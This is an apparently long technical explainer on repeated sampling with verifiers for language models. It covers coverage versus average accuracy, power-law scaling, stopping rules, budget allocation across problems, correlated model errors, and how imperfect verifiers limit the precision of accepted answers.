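Suppose for now that the verifier is perfect. As in the textbook proof, a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt needs 1/p attempts on average. It needs about 3/p for a 95% chance of success. At p = 1%, it needs 100 attempts on average and about 300 for a 95% chance.

Benchmarks usually report an average of p over many problems rather than p for each problem, which makes retrying look much more effective than it is.

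### Averages hide the hard problems

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers to each problem in several benchmarks. One model, Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 128 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems with known final answers. Iyengar reanalysed these answers in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and found that the model solved the average problem 27% of the time. If its success rate were 27% on every problem, ten attempts would solve 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%, of them. The measured rates for the individual problems give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

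The same effect appears with just two problems, one with p = 0.5 and the other with p = 0.04, which also average 0.27. Ten attempts almost certainly solve the first problem but have only a 34% chance of solving the second, so the expected coverage is 67%. The average number of attempts needed is 13.5 (2 for the first problem, 25 for the second), whereas an estimate from the average p would be 1/0.27, or fewer than four. Estimates based on the average p are always too optimistic in this way, because the failure probability (1 − p)^k curves upwards as a function of p, so spreading the values of p around their average raises the average failure rate.

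Newer systems show the same pattern. *Verifiable pXRD* (2026) tested AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) on determining crystal structures from X-ray measurements. One agent was right in 68.8% of single attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have failed all eight attempts on about one problem in 10,000, but it did so on two of the 20 problems tested.

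*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) measures how much the question matters when a scoring program picks the best of 64 answers. Across 185 collections of scored answers, differences between questions typically accounted for about three quarters of the variance in whether the chosen answer was right, and luck in the sampling accounted for the rest.

### Coverage curves

To estimate coverage at k attempts, Brown and colleagues drew a single set of N answers, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the probability that k answers picked at random from the set would include at least one correct answer. This probability is 1 − (N − c choose k)/(N choose k), where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k answers from N. With one correct answer among four, three of the six possible pairs exclude it, so coverage at two attempts is 50%.

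Coverage kept rising for thousands of attempts. On programming-contest problems, coverage for the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On a set of real software bugs, coverage for an agent using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

Many of the curves roughly followed a power law, with the negative logarithm of coverage shrinking in proportion to k^−b for some constant b. When coverage is high, this negative logarithm nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. The power law seems odd at first because the chance that any one problem remains unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially.

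Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that both are true. The easiest case to calculate is a benchmark whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing all k attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). After ten attempts, 9% of the problems remain unsolved, compared with 0.1% if p were 0.5 for all of them. The easy problems are solved early, so the remaining ones are mostly hard. In general, the unsolved share falls like k^−b if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), and under mild conditions only if it does. A small b means that many problems have p close to zero.

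Under a power law with exponent b, halving the unsolved share multiplies the number of attempts needed by 2^(1/b), as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, measured b ≈ 0.34 for a small Llama model on programming exercises, so each halving takes nearly eight times as many attempts. If p were 0.27 on every problem, two or three extra attempts would be enough to halve the unsolved share.

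When b is 1 or less, the expected number of attempts for a randomly chosen problem is infinite, even if p is above zero for every problem. In the evenly spread example, this number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Meir and colleagues note that b below 1 is the more common case for language models.

Extrapolating such a curve is risky. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem cannot in general determine coverage for more than n attempts, even with unlimited problems. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of a million problems and solves half. This could happen if p is 0.5 for every problem, in which case ten attempts would solve 99.9% of them. It could also happen if the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, in which case ten attempts would still solve 50%.

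Training can also raise a model's single-attempt accuracy without adding much coverage. In one comparison in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy from 19.7% to 31.6%, but the trained model solved only 12 of the 377 questions that the original had never solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that coverage over many attempts can even fall while single-attempt accuracy rises. Anyone choosing a generator for a checking loop should therefore compare coverage at the number of attempts they can run.

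### What a verifier is worth

Coverage is the success rate a perfect verifier would achieve. Brown and colleagues sampled answers to MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to select the correct ones by majority voting, with a model trained to score answers, and with a combination of the two. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while majority voting stalled near 43% and the largest gain from any of the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A verifier that could recognise a correct answer would therefore have added more than 50 percentage points, and almost all of the extra sampling was useless without one.

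Some of this gap may be due to luck, because coverage on MATH only requires the right final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the right answer to easier, grade-school problems, and judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them. Luck is a bigger problem on multiple-choice tests, where random guessing among four options reaches 94% coverage after ten attempts.

A good check for the crystal structures was to calculate the X-ray pattern that a proposed structure would produce and compare it with the measured one. The agent's eight attempts included a correct structure for 18 of the 20 problems, and in all 18 the candidate whose pattern fit best was correct. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts of every system on the leaderboard and found that a perfect verifier choosing among them would reach 98.9%.

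### When no attempt succeeds

If p is zero, the loop never ends, and no one can tell this by watching it run, because every rejection looks the same. Brown and colleagues ran eight models from the Pythia family on the programming-contest problems and got no correct programs, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

A run of failures does limit how large p can be. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

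p ≈ 3/n.

If a model fails all n of its attempts at a problem, the 95% upper confidence bound on p, its chance of success per attempt, is about 3/n. If p were larger, the chance of n straight failures would have been below 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 1,024 failures, the bound is about 0.29%. The approximation is poor for small n, so it is better to use the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For a software problem that Opus 4.8 failed four times out of four, the exact formula shows only that p is below 53%.

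The probability that p is below 3/n depends on how common hopeless problems are to begin with, so the rule doesn't guarantee that it is 95%. The rule also requires independent attempts, because a thousand repeats of the same wrong answer provide no more evidence than one failure.

To limit the number of attempts, the user chooses p_min, the smallest success probability per attempt that they'd be sorry to miss. The system makes up to 3/p_min attempts, returns the first accepted answer, and abstains if there is none. With p_min = 1%, the limit is 300 attempts, and any problem whose success probability per attempt, p, is at least 1% gets an answer with probability 95% or more. If the system abstains, either p is below 1% or the model was unlucky in a way that happens less than one time in 20.

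This guarantee can be expensive. If an attempt costs 10 cents and the answer is worth 20 euros, an attempt pays for itself only when p is above p_min = 0.5%. Showing at 95% confidence that p is below this level takes 600 attempts, which cost 60 euros, or three times what the answer is worth. The ratio is the same at any prices, because it takes 3/p_min attempts and each costs p_min times the value of the answer. Someone who only wants to save money has to give up sooner, relying on experience with similar problems.

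A long run of failures can also mean that the problem is faulty. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at one of the grade-school problems because the answer key was wrong.

### Restarting runs of unknown length

An agent may finish a task in two minutes on one attempt and run for hours without progress on another, so the loop also needs a time limit for each run. With a fixed limit t, the expected total time is the average time spent per run, counting stopped runs as t, divided by the chance that a run succeeds within t. Anyone who knows the distribution of running times can choose the t that minimizes this total.

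Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman found a schedule in 1993 for users who know nothing about the distribution. The time limits, in units of a minute, say, are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each extension of the list adds a copy of everything so far, followed by the next power of two. The 15 limits above consist of eight of one minute, four of two minutes, two of four and one of eight, so each length gets eight minutes in total. The totals are equal again each time a new power of two appears.

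Suppose the best limit, unknown to the user, is six minutes. An eight-minute run is at least as likely to succeed as a six-minute one and takes at most a third longer. The schedule divides its time equally among the run lengths in use, and the number of lengths grows only logarithmically with the total time. The schedule is therefore slower than the best fixed limit by at most a logarithmic factor, and no schedule can guarantee to beat that bound by more than a constant factor without knowing the distribution. Drawing each limit t at random with probability proportional to 1/t² works about as well.

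The guarantee applies to runs that start from scratch. An agent making steady progress on a three-hour task loses its work at every restart, so the one-minute runs are wasted. A sensible time unit is at least as long as the quickest plausible solution would take.

### Giving up on a problem

People who use AI models at scale usually have one budget for many problems. If they retry each problem until it is solved before moving to the next, the first one the model cannot solve uses up the rest of the budget. Meir and colleagues propose making one attempt at each problem, then repeating this with the problems that remain unsolved. They prove that this solves the most problems for a given budget if the attempts are independent and nothing is known about the problems in advance. Untried problems should come first because a problem the model has just failed to solve is more likely to be hard than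 one it has not tried.

On the software bugs from Brown and colleagues' data, cycling through the bugs reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because few developers would retry a single bug without limit. In the long run, both methods solve the same problems.

Knowing something about the problems changes the best order. If the attempts have to be shared out beforehand, the aim is to maximise the expected number of solved problems. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) writes this number as the sum of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all problems, where p is the chance that one attempt solves the problem and N is the number of attempts it receives. Giving one more attempt to a problem that already has k adds p(1 − p)^k to the sum. A tenth attempt adds 0.039 at p = 0.1, but only about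 0.001 at p = 0.5, where the first nine have almost certainly solved the problem, and at p = 0.001, where the tenth will almost certainly fail.

Many methods nevertheless give the hardest problems the most attempts. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested several such rules, giving them the true values of p. The best rule achieved at least half of the possible gain over splitting attempts equally on benchmarks that the model mostly solved, but no rule achieved more than 13% of it on benchmarks that the model mostly failed.

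A verifier lets the loop adapt after each attempt, and the next attempt should go to the unsolved problem with the highest estimated p. Bae took these estimates from a related model's past results on the same problems. For a very weak model with an average of 16 attempts per MATH problem, this raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. Using strong language models to estimate difficulty from the text alone added at most 1.7 points on such workloads, because they could not predict which problems would be hard for a weak model. On easier benchmarks, even estimates from past results sometimes made performance worse. For questions without past results, taking turns is still the best policy Bae tested.

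Reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) don't seem to make these choices well themselves. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave them exams with visible point values and a single budget for the whole exam, and they failed to ration their effort across the questions. For now, it seems safer to let the program that runs the loop decide when to move on.

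### Why a second model helps less than expected

When one model fails to solve a problem, trying another is more likely to help if the two tend to fail on different problems. Suppose each fails on 30% of problems. If their failures are independent, both fail on only 9%, but if they fail on the same problems, the second model solves nothing new.

Real models are closer to the second case. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. On 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Mixing their attempts added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 expected if the models had failed independently. Using more systems doesn't remove the problem either. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 software issues were not solved by any of the 175 systems that had tried them.

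*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and measured β, the share of questions that all of them get wrong. No method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. On open-ended tasks, estimates based on how strongly pairs of models agree were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, so testing models two at a time isn't enough to estimate β. On multiple-choice questions β was close to zero, though with 67 models some of the correct answers may well be lucky guesses.

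Models that fail on the same question don't always give the same wrong answer, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect verifier choosing among their answers would score 98.4%.

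Choosing models from different developers should help somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or base architecture make more similar errors. It also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, and these are the models most people would want to combine.

A stronger model can still be worth using on problems that a cheap one leaves unsolved, and Meir and colleagues recommend using the models in that order. Starting with the cheap model can save a lot of money. At 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues paid $10.80 for five attempts at every software bug with DeepSeek's model, which solved 29.6% of them. One attempt at every bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

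## What happens when the check accepts some wrong answers

The textbook loop never returns a wrong answer because its verifier never accepts one. Most checks on AI answers are less reliable: test suites miss some bugs, and AI judges miss some errors. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, the loop still stops, usually sooner than it would with a perfect verifier. But some of the answers it returns are wrong, and allowing more attempts at each problem does not reduce the share of returned answers that are wrong.

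### The precision ceiling

Each attempt at a given problem is correct with probability p. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p), so the verifier accepts an attempt with probability s = τp + f(1 − p).

The loop reaches attempt k only if the verifier rejected the k − 1 attempts before it, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1). Multiplying by a and adding up over the first N attempts gives the chance of returning a correct answer:

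a × [1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(N−1)] = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The chance of returning a wrong answer is the same expression with f(1 − p) in place of a. Both contain the factor 1 − (1 − s)^N, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which cancels in their ratio. So the precision is a/s however long the loop runs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that collecting all N answers and picking one of the accepted ones at random gives the same formula.

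Here are the outcomes for a verifier with τ = 0.95 and f = 0.05, which judges 95% of correct answers and 95% of wrong answers properly:

| Success probability, p | Attempts allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 19% | 4% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| 0.02 | 10 | 14% | 36% | 49% |
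| 0.02 | 100 | 28% | 72% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 99% | 1% |

The precision is 83% at p = 0.2 and 28% at p = 0.02. When the model cannot solve a problem, a loop with a sound verifier uses up its budget and abstains. This loop, whose verifier accepts some wrong answers, returns a wrong answer after 20 attempts on average, so users can no longer rely on it to abstain on such problems.

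The effect of the verifier is easier to see in odds. Among accepted answers, the odds of correct to wrong are

p/(1 − p) × τ/f.

When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by τ/f, which is 19 here. For a generator with p = 0.2, the odds rise from 1:4 to 19:4. With p = 0.02, they rise from 1:49 to only 19:49, so an accepted answer is still more likely to be wrong than right.

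If the verifier is sound, rejecting half of the correct answers only adds time, but if f is above zero, halving τ while f stays the same also halves the odds that an accepted answer is correct. A stricter verifier is still worth having if f falls by a larger factor than τ. For example, a verifier that accepts only half of the correct answers but 0.1% of the wrong ones multiplies the odds by 500, which gives a precision of 91% at p = 0.02.

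At p = 0.02, that verifier needs 91 attempts on average, whereas the laxer one needs 15. A sound verifier with τ = 0.95 would need 53, so a loop that finishes quickly may do so because it accepts wrong answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) proves that a loop that repeats until acceptance takes 1/s attempts on average. It also derives how far the loop falls short of perfect accuracy. That formula implies that the loop improves accuracy over a single unchecked answer by p(1 − p)(τ − f)/s, so a verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often does not improve accuracy.

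Measured verifiers can be much worse than the one in the table. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested an AI checker on proofs for problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. In one setting the checker accepted 48 of 50 valid proofs and 13 of 58 invalid ones, so τ was 96%, f was about 22%, and τ/f was a little over 4. With only 58 invalid proofs, the true f could be anywhere from about 14% to 35%. If the measured rates carried over, the checker would raise the precision of a generator that is right 50% of the time to 81%, one that is right 20% of the time to 52%, and one that is right 2% of the time to 8%.

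### How small f has to be

Solving the odds formula for f gives the largest false acceptance rate that still allows a precision P:

f = τ × p/(1 − p) × (1 − P)/P.

For a precision of 99.9% at p = 0.02 and τ = 1, f must be about 0.00002, which means the verifier accepts about one wrong answer in 49,000. Testing this requires running the verifier on answers known to be wrong and counting how many it accepts. If it accepts none of n wrong answers, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/n on f. The table gives the number of wrong answers needed to show a precision of 99.9%.

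| Success probability, p | Largest allowed f | Wrong answers to test, none accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.00025 | 12,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.00002 | 150,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 3 million |

If the verifier accepts one of the wrong answers, the test needs about 230,000 of them instead of 150,000. Someone also has to know that all of these answers are wrong, which requires a more reliable check than the one being tested. If such a check were easy to run, the loop would use it directly.

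The test answers must also resemble the wrong answers that the verifier will check in use, so random mistakes are unsuitable, even though they are easy to produce by the hundred thousand. A proven bound on f makes this testing unnecessary. For example, sixteen rounds of Freivalds' test provably bring f below 0.00002.

As a search goes on, the check must also accept a smaller share of wrong answers to keep the results as reliable. *NOVA* (2026) models systems that look for new knowledge and keep whatever passes a check. Once the easy discoveries are in the collection, few candidates are both new and correct, but mistakes are as easy to make as before. Suppose the check accepts every correct candidate and 1% of the wrong ones. If one candidate in ten is a genuine discovery, 92% of what the system adds is correct. If one in a thousand is, only 9% is correct with the same check. *NOVA* adds that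 when a system learns from its own collection, the errors it has accepted also affect its later candidates.

### Why a late acceptance deserves less trust

Because the attempts are independent, the precision for any one problem is the same on the hundredth attempt as on the first, but the precision across many problems falls with each attempt.

Suppose half of 1,000 problems are easy for the model (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.01). The verifier accepts all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The model retries each problem until the verifier accepts an answer.

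| Attempt | Problems still open | Share of these that are hard | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 455 | 27 | 6% |
| 2 | 518 | 91% | 47 | 24 | 33% |
| 3 | 447 | 99% | 8 | 22 | 72% |
| 4 | 416 | 99.9% | 5 | 21 | 82% |
| 5 | 391 | 99.99% | 4 | 19 | 83% |

In every round, 83% of the accepted answers to hard problems are wrong, compared with 0.6% for easy problems. Nearly all the easy problems leave the loop in the first two rounds, so the later rounds contain mostly hard ones. False acceptances fall only from 27 to 19 per round, while correct ones fall from 455 to 4.

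Even for a user who sees only one problem, each rejection is evidence that the problem is hard for the model, and so that the answer eventually accepted is more likely to be wrong. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They assume that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that the verifier accepts all correct answers and a fixed share f of wrong ones. The expected chance that the first accepted answer is wrong then rises strictly with the number of attempts it took. With f = 5%, a model that never solves a problem still gets an answer accepted about once in 20 attempts, so a single acceptance after 20 attempts is hardly evidence of a solution.

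Rao and colleagues also measured the effect. The language model Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers to each problem in a set of mathematics problems, and the verifier compared each final answer with a stored one. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took for the verifier to accept at least one answer and reject at least one. They drew 100 accepted answers at random from each group and divided them among three mathematicians with PhDs, so that each answer had one reader, who did not know which group it came from.

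| Attempts needed | Wrong according to mathematicians | Wrong according to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wrong according to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the increase from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the increase from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance. The two AI judges each checked 1,000 answers per group, and their results showed the same trend, though with far fewer errors than the mathematicians reported.

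All of these answers had already matched the stored final answer, so many of the errors are presumably in the reasoning, where the model reached the right result by luck. The AI judges had instructions to fail such answers. Other errors come from the stored answers. In one example, the question asked for two values and the stored answer contained only one. The 28% figure is likely too high for first acceptances in general, because the first group leaves out problems on which both of the first two answers passed, and those are probably the easiest.

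In another experiment, they deliberately damaged the verifier by replacing 20% of the stored answers with "0". The model produced the false answer in 4.3% of cases with two attempts per problem, and in 28.1% with sixteen. Independent attempts with a 2.2% chance each would give roughly the same rates, so a small f accumulates over attempts just as a small p does.

### The cost of errors and the best number of attempts

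Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c, and abstaining scores 0. An accepted answer that is correct with probability q scores q − c(1 − q) on average, so returning it beats abstaining only if q is above c/(1 + c). If the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a correct one, q must be above 80%.

For a single problem with a known p, an accepted answer is equally likely to be correct on every attempt. If we ignore the compute that attempts take, it is therefore best either to keep trying until an answer is accepted or not to try at all. Stopping after a set number of attempts makes sense only because users rarely know p, and the answers they accept become less reliable as the easy problems drop out.

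In the example with 1,000 problems, the precision is 94% on the first attempt and 67% on the second. At c = 4, the best policy is to make one attempt and abstain if the verifier rejects it. At c = 1, a second attempt is worth making, but a third is not. At c = 20, the threshold is 95%, so even the first attempt is not worth making.

The best-known measurements of this are in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). The paper used HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises with a few tests each, and treated those tests as the verifier. It then used the much larger test suites of HumanEval+, an extended version, to decide whether an accepted program was really correct. One exercise asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded every number down to a whole number, but it passed the original tests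 because they contained only whole numbers.

Each model wrote 200 programs per exercise. The researchers shuffled their order 1,000 times, and for every limit K up to 200 they returned the first program that passed within K attempts. A correct program scored 1, and the penalty for a wrong one was set at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. There was no penalty for making more attempts. The best limit was zero attempts when the penalty for a wrong program was high enough. At a penalty of 4, it was at most five attempts for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

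Stroebl and colleagues explain the result with a mix of easy and hard tasks like the one above. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that 58% of the tasks were easy, with an average p of 0.87, and the rest were hard, with an average p of 0.13. They put f at 25%. With these values, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 16% on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third. In this model, the best limit is at most three attempts if the penalty for an error is at least 0.7, and zero if the penalty is 10.

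Not all the measured curves looked like this. The share of wrong answers rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. The best limit on attempts was much higher for those models, especially when the penalty for a wrong answer was small, and the researchers could not explain the difference intuitively. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the exercises are easy by today's standards, so "at most five" is not a rule for current systems. The calculation behind it still applies, with new values of p, f and c.

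### Strong models, weak models and two error rates

Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, was right more often on a single unchecked attempt than some models' accepted programs were, so those models could not match it even with unlimited attempts.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* appears to find the opposite with the same exercises and tests. Across 17 models, stronger models had a larger share of their wrong programs accepted, with a nearly perfect rank correlation of 0.97 between ability and acceptance rate. The share was 1.5% for the weakest model and 31% for GPT-4o.

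The two results measure different things, although papers use "false positive rate" for both. The figures of 1.5% and 31% are values of f, the share of *wrong* programs that pass. The other result concerns the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many wrong programs the model writes. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. Out of 1,000 attempts each:

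| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Share of wrong programs accepted, f | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 13.5 | 31 |
| Wrong share of accepted programs | 12% | 3% |

So the strong model's mistakes are about 20 times as likely to pass as the weak model's, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more reliable. f may be higher for the strong model because its mistakes are mostly near misses, such as mishandling an unusual input, while many of a weak model's programs fail on any test.

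When someone upgrades the generator, the old f therefore no longer applies. If a new model raises p from 50% to 60% but also raises f from 5% to 15%, precision falls from 95% to 91%.

When the verifier produces a score, adjusting the pass mark can remove the effect. This isn't possible with a test suite that only reports pass or fail. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used 19 scoring models to check answers from two Llama 3.1 models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When the pass mark was set separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would give.

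### Taking the answer with the highest score

A system with a scoring verifier can also generate N answers and return the one with the highest score. Its accuracy then depends on how reliable the very highest scores are, which τ and f alone do not determine.

Take two scorers that rate each answer high, middle or low:

| Score | Scorer A, correct answers | Scorer A, wrong answers | Scorer B, correct answers | Scorer B, wrong answers |
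|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Middle | 45% | 9% | 85% | 5% |
| Low | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |

If a score of "middle" is enough to pass, both scorers have τ = 95% and f = 10%, and both reach a precision of 70% at p = 0.2. But with enough candidates, at least one will almost certainly score high, and the system will return a high-scoring answer. Of the answers rated high, 93% are correct for scorer A but only 33% for scorer B, because the few wrong answers that scorer B passes get high scores. With scorer B, accuracy rises from 20% with one candidate to a peak of 56% with eight or nine, then falls to 34% with 64.

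*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves the general result that accuracy approaches the precision at the top of the score range as N grows. It also shows that either method can be more accurate in practice. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, picking the answer with the highest combined score from several verifiers was right 86–93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting answers with AI judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, picking the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for using a single AI judge's verdict.

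On real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, an AI verifier scored each fix by estimating the probability that it was correct. Choosing the fix with the highest score worked better than applying any pass mark tested. With 16 candidates, the advantage was 4.4 percentage points. With a single candidate, a pass mark of 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

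That comparison counts an abstention as a failure, just like a wrong answer. Picking the highest-scoring candidate always returns an answer, even when all N are bad. Where a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the system also needs a minimum score below which it abstains.

### When a small f is good enough

An attempt is wrong and accepted with probability at most f, so the chance of accepting a wrong answer at least once in N attempts is at most N × f. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* uses this bound to compare the loop with one whose verifier has the same τ but never accepts a wrong answer. The imperfect verifier lowers the chance of success by at most N times the average f. With f = 0.01% and 100 attempts, that is at most one percentage point. With f = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 attempts and no longer guarantees anything.

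The bound allows a user to set the budget and the verifier's quality together. With a sound verifier, 3/p_min attempts are enough to solve, with 95% probability, any problem whose p is at least p_min. To keep the chance of a wrong answer below some tolerance over that many attempts, it is enough that

f ≤ tolerance × p_min/3.

For p_min = 1% and a tolerance of 1%, the budget is 300 attempts and f must be at most 0.0033%. At f = 0.1%, a problem the model can't solve would end in a wrong answer 26% of the time.

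Precision can be low even when the chance of error per problem is low. If at most 1% of problems end in a wrong answer and half end in a correct one, at least 98% of the returned answers are correct. But if only 1% end in a correct answer, up to half of the returned answers may be wrong. On a very hard set of problems, the user therefore needs a much smaller f, or another way to decide which problems to attempt.

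An average f, like an average p, can hide large differences between problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that the few tests contestants can see gave an f of zero on most programming-contest problems and a high f on a few. In the HumanEval experiment, Stroebl and colleagues found that fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct on 70 of 150 exercises, and these exercises caused most of the trouble. Writing better tests for such problems may therefore help more than making the verifier slightly better on every problem.

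If f is too large or unknown, earlier runs can still provide a limited guarantee. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) assumes that the user has a collection of earlier runs in which every answer has been marked right or wrong. In each round, the method compares the new answer's recent verifier scores with those of wrong answers from the same round of the earlier runs. From this it calculates a number E, the strength of the evidence that the new answer is correct. By construction, E averages at most 1 when the answer is wrong.

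By Markov's inequality, a wrong answer then reaches E = 400 with probability at most 1/400. If the loop has 20 rounds and accepts the first answer with E of at least 400, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer is at most 20/400, or 5%. The attempts don't have to be independent. The bound holds even if the generator adapts to the verifier's earlier verdicts, provided that the new run comes from the same process as the recorded ones.

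The method needs a lot of data, because E can never exceed the number of recorded wrong answers for that round plus one. A threshold of 400 therefore requires at least 399 recorded wrong answers in every round. Thresholds set this way can be stricter than necessary, so Hegazy and colleagues use the recorded runs to lower them all by the same factor, as far as the 5% limit allows. The guarantee limits the chance that a run ends in a wrong answer, and it counts abstentions as harmless. If the rule accepts an answer in only one run out of ten, a 5% limit still allows half of the accepted answers to be wrong.

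## Checking the same answer several times, or step by step

Extra checking can help because a verifier's acceptance is more reliable when it accepts fewer wrong answers. One option is to collect several verdicts on each finished answer and follow the majority. The other is to check each step while the generator is still writing.

### Repeated verdicts

Suppose an AI judge, meaning a language model asked whether an answer is correct, accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If nine such judges erred independently, a majority would accept a wrong answer 10% of the time and a correct one 99.9% of the time. One acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 3, and a majority of nine would multiply them by about 10. Acceptance by all nine would multiply them by 3^9, or almost 20,000, but requiring all nine to accept would mean rejecting 61% of correct answers.

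Repetition works like this in Freivalds' test because each round uses new coin tosses. Asking a language model to check an answer again also adds new randomness, but the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge, and the answer contains the same misleading argument.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* models this by giving each answer its own propensity q, the chance that a single verdict accepts it. Verdicts on the same answer are independent. With enough verdicts, the majority accepts almost every answer with q above one half and rejects almost every answer with q below it. Extra verdicts average out the randomness of single verdicts, but they can't help reject a wrong answer with q above one half.

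Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that one verdict accepts, and T_k and F_k the shares that a majority of k verdicts accepts. Since precision depends on the ratio of the two, k verdicts give a lower precision than one exactly when

F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁,

that is, when false acceptances grow by a larger factor than true ones. It isn't enough that false acceptances grow. In the paper's two examples, 40% of attempts are correct. Among the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive (q = 0.75) and the rest are not (q = 0.05).

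| Correct answers | Verdicts | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% always pass, 10% never do | One | 90% | 47% | 56% |
| 90% always pass, 10% never do | Very many | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| All have q = 0.6 | One | 60% | 47% | 46% |
| All have q = 0.6 | Very many | 100% | 60% | 53% |

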